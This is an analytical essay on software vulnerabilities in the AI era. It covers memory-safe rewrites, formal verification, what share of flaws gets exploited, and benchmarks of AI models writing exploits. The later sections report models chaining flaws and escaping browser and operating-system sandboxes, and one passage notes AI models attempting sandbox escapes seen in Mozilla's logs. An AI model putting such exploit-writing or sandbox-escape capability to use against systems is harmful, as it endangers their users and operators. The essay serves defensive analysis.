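Android is the best-documented test of this approach. Its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

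The number of memory errors also fell, so their smaller share wasn't due only to growth in other kinds of vulnerability. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, and Google's projection for 2024 was 36. If 223 was 76% of the total and 36 was 24%, then Android's known vulnerabilities of all kinds fell from about 293 to 150, while those that weren't memory errors rose from about 70 to 114. The new languages removed most memory errors but didn't prevent other flaws. The rise in these may reflect more code, or researchers turning to flaws that were still common.

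Memory errors in Android fell substantially even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If the number of vulnerabilities in a piece of code decays exponentially and they last 2.5 years on average, new code should have about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. In Google's simulation, vulnerabilities fell sharply once most new code was in safe languages, even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

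This works only if old code keeps getting safer as expected. The 15- and 20-year-old bugs that AI found in Firefox suggest that some old code had more flaws than it seemed to. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical overflow in Android's code for making preview images. An attacker might be able to exploit it without the phone's owner tapping anything. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the component is written in C++ and dates from 2017, though it's unclear when the flaw entered it. The same update fixed 216 flaws, more than the estimated total for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components.

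The new code looks far safer. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory vulnerability, fixed before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on one flaw, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they had found only 1% of its memory vulnerabilities, the true rate would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

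Replacing old code is harder. Mozilla wrote that it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. Aas expects AI to make such rewrites much easier, particularly for projects with thorough tests. He also argues that eliminating a kind of bug from a program is better than hoping AI finds every instance.

Developers can sometimes remove a kind of flaw without changing programming languages. Objects in JavaScript inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the prototypes in its privileged process. Mozilla made these prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing each route separately. It later found in its logs that AI models had tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

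### Proving a kernel correct

Formal verification can rule out far more than memory errors. People write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof concerns a single program.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core that controls how programs use memory and communicate). seL4's developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C code and that one program can't read or alter another's data without permission. Buffer overflows are impossible in the verified code because they would make it depart from the specification.

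The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. At the same rate, a 30-million-line Linux kernel would take 100,000 person-years. This estimate is crude because later projects can reuse the tools, while larger programs may be harder to verify per line.

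The verified code has grown to about 10,000 lines, and its developers say that nobody has found a departure from the specification since they completed the first proof in 2009. By Geer's rule of thumb, we would expect 400 flaws of all kinds in a program of that size, so the record is hard to explain by luck. An absence of vulnerabilities alone would be unremarkable, because we would expect only one at Veracode's density of 0.1 per thousand lines. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every type of unverified code in the kernel.

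The guarantee depends on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

- about 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly code are correct;
- the 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state;
- the processor and memory behave as the mathematical model describes;
- devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave.

Rowhammer violates the assumption about memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every way information can leak. The developers say this is false, because the model leaves out timing. Spectre did not invalidate the proof, but the proof had never covered the timing channel that Spectre used.

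Researchers can extend the model once they know about such a channel. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes "time protection", which lets an operating system stop a program from using timing to learn which parts of memory another program has accessed. But someone had to recognise the danger before anyone could specify or prove protection against it.

New hardware also requires new proofs. For 64-bit Arm processors, Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's verification, completed the proof of correct behaviour in 2024, a security proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026).

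### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies the effort of writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to verified software. It reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperform systems built specifically to search for proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes another AI system, which proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. People had already worked out what those theorems should state, so the benchmark tests only part of the work of verification.

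Two much larger projects followed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library, which is seven times the length of the original seL4 proof.

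Google DeepMind used the AI framework AlphaProof Code to verify part of the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof about the encryption protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

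UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. DeepMind also tested the framework on older versions of Signal with known flaws. The framework correctly identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This check is useful because a system that "proved" a flawed version secure could not be trusted.

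AI has therefore greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, but it's hard to say by how much. DeepMind didn't disclose what its project cost, and the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work made the project faster. We also can't compare the four weeks directly with seL4's 25 person-years, because that figure includes designing and building the kernel. Both companies have an interest in showing what their models can do, although a proof checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it.

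People still have to make sure the specification is right. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to using AI agents with F\*, a programming language designed for proofs, warns that agents can produce far more than people can review. Nobody needs to read millions of lines of proof if a computer has checked them, but a mistake in the specification can make them all useless. Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

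### Rules that aren't in the code

Saxe argued in October 2026 that even superintelligent AI couldn't simply fix every security bug, partly because some fixes depend on rules that aren't in the code. In his example, a medical database wrongly shows patients' records to nurse practitioners as well as doctors. A person has to supply the hospital's rule about who may see the records, and sometimes nobody has yet decided what the rule should be.

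Formal verification doesn't solve this problem. If an AI system wrote the specification by studying the program, it would probably conclude that both doctors and nurse practitioners are allowed to see the records. It could then prove that the program meets this specification, and the flaw would still be there.

Saxe gives another example of how much a proof depends on its assumptions. Suppose a program has been proven not to leak secrets or alter protected files as long as the data it receives is safe. Its owner has it download data from a trusted website, which an attacker then takes over. The proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds. Many programs depend in this way on systems that belong to other organisations, which don't share their code.

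Saxe is right that nobody can recover a rule from code that doesn't contain it, but that doesn't make the supply of flaws from missing rules endless. A hospital has a finite number of access rules, and an AI system could list everyone the program lets in and ask the hospital to approve the list.

Models can also infer some rules that a program doesn't state. In one of the twelve bugs Mozilla published, an attacker who had taken over a website's process could send any wallpaper image to the browser's privileged process for decoding. This would be dangerous only if the image decoder also had a flaw, so to find the bug, the model had to recognise that the privileged process shouldn't trust images from that source. Mozilla described this kind of reasoning as difficult to automate. A browser's security rules are also much the same for all its users, whereas every hospital has its own. Saxe's problem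 is therefore probably less serious for platforms than for software that serves one organisation.

### What can be closed off

Developers can permanently eliminate the flaws that a language or a proof rules out, as long as its assumptions hold. If they rewrote the photograph routine in ordinary Rust, a caption couldn't overwrite adjacent memory, so even a more capable model would find no overflow there. They could also prove that the routine returns exactly the caption, name, camera model and location stored in each file. Eliminating memory errors could remove a large part of the present supply of vulnerabilities, since these errors are common in older platforms and AI models are good at finding them.

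Now suppose the browser gains a button for posting photographs to a public page, which also displays the details stored in each file. The routine still reads the location correctly and the proof still holds, but strangers can now see where the user lives. The browser has a new vulnerability because its developers are using the routine for a new purpose. The same would happen in Saxe's hospital if it had allowed nurse practitioners to see the records and later prohibited this. New hardware, or new knowledge about old hardware, can also make correct code vulnerable.

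Developers can't permanently prevent the discovery of new kinds of vulnerability, but each new AI model won't necessarily find many of them. Discoveries as far-reaching as Spectre have been rare, and one change to a shared component can protect many programs. New kinds could sustain the supply only if AI discovered them much faster than people have, and there is no public evidence of that so far.

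Familiar logic errors are probably a more important source of new vulnerabilities in the near term. They accounted for many of the estimated 114 Android vulnerabilities in 2024 that weren't memory errors, and neither Rust nor a proof will prevent them unless somebody first works out what the software should allow.

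## How many vulnerabilities can be exploited

Attackers can exploit only some of the flaws that a search finds. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades and a handful in the next two. In ten programs it reached the top grade, full control over what the program does next.

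We can't turn this into a fixed fraction for other software, because exploitability depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw, what protections are in place and how skilled the attacker is, all of which change.

### What decides whether a flaw is exploitable

Suppose an attacker sends the browser a photograph whose caption overflows the memory reserved for it. To take over the routine instead of just crashing it, the attacker usually has to know where certain code sits in memory. Many operating systems vary that location (memory randomisation), so the attacker needs a second flaw that reveals it. The sandbox then limits what the captured routine can do. Access controls can further restrict each program to the files and services it needs. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux with many of these protections on by default, compares such controls to the lock on an interior door.

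Whether an attacker can exploit a program can depend on the access they start with. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them remotely. Even after several thousand scans, the kernel's protections kept the model from exploiting them. It did much better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the computer. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or four flaws to gain complete control of the machine.

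Protections are sometimes missing where people expect them. The model found a 17-year-old overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. Compilers often add a check that catches this kind of overflow, but FreeBSD's settings left it out of this routine, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise the location of its kernel. Someone reading the code might have assumed the check was there and judged the overflow unexploitable, but the model wrote a working exploit that let anyone on the internet take over the server.

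Carlini and colleagues expect protections that only make an attack tedious to weaken considerably, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect barriers such as memory randomisation to remain useful. According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, RAND found that people took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. In less than a day, and for under $2,000, Mythos Preview wrote one that combined several known Linux flaws. As exploits get cheaper, an attacker with a given budget can use more flaws, even if the software doesn't change.

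Developers can also make flaws harder to use without finding them. Chrome's Site Isolation runs different websites in separate processes. Lbath and colleagues say it covers 94 bugs, reported from 2014 to 2018, that let one site bypass its separation from another. They also say that reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. Other researchers removed 50% to 85% of the Linux kernel's attack surface, the part an attacker can reach, by tailoring the kernel to what a machine needs. Lbath and colleagues found no test of these measures against attackers who use AI, so we don't know how much of the benefit will last.

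How many vulnerabilities can be exploited also depends on what the attacker knows. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier and David Lie, Schneier on Security) argues that models are probably weakest on software unlike their training data, such as that in medical devices. An attacker who knows that field could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and together they might exploit a flaw that neither could exploit alone.

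### How many vulnerabilities attackers have used

Every exploited vulnerability was exploitable on at least one system, but attackers may never use most of the exploitable ones. Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited range from about 0.2% to 6%.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos attribute two older figures to security research companies, 2.6% to Kenna Security and about 6% to the Cyentia Institute. The 0.2% comes from Google's threat-intelligence team, as quoted in Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) give enough detail to calculate other figures. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities.

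| Origin of the figure | Exploited | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenna Security | During 2019 | Vulnerabilities it tracked | 2.6% |
| Cyentia Institute | In any year so far | Published CVEs | About 6% |
| CISA | 1,484 by the end of 2025 | More than 200,000 CVEs | Under 0.75% |
| Flashpoint | 239 in the first half of 2026 | 21,667 disclosures in the same period | 1.1% |
| VulnCheck | 14 by mid-2026 | 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI | 1.3% |
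| Google | Number not given | Vulnerabilities found in the first half of 2026 | About 0.2% |

The period a figure covers makes a large difference. A cumulative figure such as Cyentia's includes attacks from many years, while a vulnerability published in June 2026 had only days or weeks to be counted in a figure for the first half of that year.

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also vary by source. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint counted 239 and CISA 82, while VulnCheck added 495 to its list. Divided by the 21,667 disclosures Flashpoint counted in the same six months, these come to 1.1%, 0.4% and 2.3%. The sources also disagree on how much disclosures grew. Flashpoint's total rose by 8%, while Google saw monthly disclosures roughly double.

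A stricter definition of exploitation lowers the share further. Kenna found that only 6% of exploited vulnerabilities were used against more than 1 in 100 organisations. Counting only those reduces Kenna's 2019 share from 2.6% to about 0.16%, slightly below Google's figure for 2026. We don't know what Google counted, so we can't conclude that exploitation has become thirteen times rarer.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos think the percentages differ mainly because the number of known vulnerabilities has grown much faster than the number of exploited ones. This probably explains part of the decline. If attackers keep using 500 vulnerabilities a year while the number of new CVEs rises from 20,000 to 100,000, the exploited share falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. Google's count of zero-days used in attacks has been fairly steady, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues,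 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

### Why unused vulnerabilities can still be dangerous

These lists include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so a share of 0.2% doesn't mean the other 99.8% are harmless. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which attacks using zero-days went on for 312 days, on average, before anyone disclosed the vulnerability.

Attackers may also start exploiting a vulnerability long after it becomes public. Of the 495 that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year before the earliest known attack, and 55 of those for more than four years.

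Attackers have more exploits than they use. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for about 4,100 of the vulnerabilities it collected (19%), 17 times the number it knew attackers were using. An attacker who already has one reliable way into a widely used program has little reason to prepare another.

The best evidence that the share of vulnerabilities known to be exploited understates the share that could be is a test on the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each. It succeeded for more than half of them, or at least 21 of the original 100, though some exploits also relied on a second flaw.

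This test doesn't show that a fifth of all CVEs are exploitable. Memory errors in a kernel are more dangerous than most flaws, and the attacker needed to have access to the machine already. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail also need a permission that most well-protected machines don't grant. But the model tried only the 40 it selected as most promising, so a more capable one might have exploited some of the other 60.

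A vulnerability may also go unused because developers fixed it in time. If everyone stopped installing updates because so few vulnerabilities are used, attackers would probably use a larger share of them.

### How well AI models write exploits

Anthropic's best-known test of exploit writing used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic says the researchers gave each model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to build an exploit from each group five times, for 250 attempts per model. An attempt fully succeeded if the exploit ran code that could copy a secret file, which a website's JavaScript should never be able to do.

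Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. In the earlier work with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

In this test, the models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine in a program that imitated part of the browser, without the process sandbox or the other layers of defence. The 181 exploits therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could take over the computer of someone using Firefox. However, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They withheld the details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws.

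The 181 exploits used far fewer than 181 bugs, although Schneier and Lie's essay calls them "181 usable attacks". Almost all the successful exploits used the same two bugs. Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs in all, and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

When Anthropic repeated the test without the two most useful bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or from 181 attempts to about 11. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the results, gives these figures from Anthropic's charts. Mozilla could therefore have stopped nearly all of the full exploits by fixing those two bugs. But the model still gained partial control in about 81% of the attempts, and a better model might turn some of those into full exploits.

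The open-source test from the start of this section also shows a jump between generations. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the second, but only one of the third. Neither gained full control of any program, while Mythos Preview did so for ten.

Other researchers have since built harder tests. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from two of them:

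- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview broke through V8's internal sandbox and ran its own code in 21 cases. No other model managed this once with the same harness, though one did it twice with a private harness.
- ExploitGym, from four universities and research institutes, uses 898 fixed flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. In two hours per flaw, with the protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%).

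These tests are only partly independent, because Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. Both tests give the model the flaw's location, so they measure exploit writing separately from discovery. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through a different flaw from the one it was given, so fixing one known flaw may not stop an attack.

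Protections still stopped the model in some tests. In a test by one of Anthropic's outside partners, the model couldn't find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

AI models have continued to get better at writing exploits, and more models can now do it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox test, the open-source test and both of the newer benchmarks. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison on browser-engine flaws in which GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, versus 14% for Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, which came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, so attackers probably have similar abilities already.

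There is less evidence that attackers have made good use of the vulnerabilities AI has found. VulnCheck counts 1.3% of vulnerabilities credited to AI as exploited, about the same as its rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have used one of the 126 CVEs from Project Glasswing, and we would expect one or two at that rate. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and says it may have prevented a large attack by finding the exploit first.

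It's also unclear whether attacks now come sooner after disclosure. Rapid7's *AI threats are here* (2026) claims that attackers are using AI and automation to shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation. Lbath and colleagues found no such change in CISA's list. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers haven't yet used these models widely. I find their evidence more convincing because they used the same public list for all five years, while Rapid7 sells security products. But CISA's list is small and would miss attacks that nobody noticed.

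### Counting combinations

Many attacks need more than one flaw, so counting combinations of flaws can give a much larger number than counting the flaws themselves. Suppose taking over a computer through its browser requires one of 50 flaws in the code that handles websites and one of two flaws in the sandbox. These 52 flaws form 50 × 2 = 100 possible combinations.

If developers fix both sandbox flaws, all 100 combinations stop working. If they fix two of the other 50 flaws instead, 96 combinations remain. Even if they fix 49 of those 50, two combinations remain, and an attacker needs only one. The number of combinations is therefore a poor measure of how much work the developers have to do. They need to know whether some step of the attack depends on only a few flaws.

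A count of combinations can also make a small change look large. If a new version of the browser adds one more sandbox flaw, the number of combinations rises from 100 to 150. A commentator could report 50 new ways to attack the browser, even though fixing that one flaw would remove them all.

In practice, developers don't know that there are exactly two sandbox flaws, and finding the last one may be very hard. The example also assumes that every flaw in one group works with every flaw in the other, which is often false. Still, it gives a good reason to search the sandbox first, as Mozilla did when it began using its own harness. The other 50 flaws also need fixing, because an attacker may find a third way out of the sandbox.

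### How many flaws an attacker needs

An attacker doesn't need an unbounded supply, because a single usable flaw can be enough. Suppose each flaw left in a program has a 1% chance of being exploitable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* flaws is exploitable is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This probability is about 10% with ten flaws left, 63% with 100, and more than 99.99% with 1,000, so the attacker would gain almost nothing from having a million.

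The same calculation shows why early repairs can seem useless. Fixing 900 of 1,000 flaws still leaves the attacker with a 63% chance of success, but fixing 90 more reduces that chance to 10%. A developer who stopped after the first 900 because the program was still exploitable would miss most of the benefit.

But better exploit writing can undo this progress. If a new model raises the chance that each flaw is exploitable from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten remaining flaws is exploitable rises to 65%, about what it was with 100 flaws and the old model. A tenfold rise is plausible, since Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many of the flaws in ExploitGym as Opus 4.6 did. The number of exploitable vulnerabilities can therefore grow for a while even as the total number falls.

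A few exploits can also reach many computers. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that if three or four collections of software run on 90% of machines, one exploit for each collection puts all of those machines at risk. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands of CVEs published that year, but attackers evidently found them worth using.

This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, but flaws in the same program usually sit behind the same protections. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to escape the sandbox, and could use any of the remaining flaws in that case but none otherwise. The chance of a successful attack is then 1%, whether ten flaws remain or a hundred.
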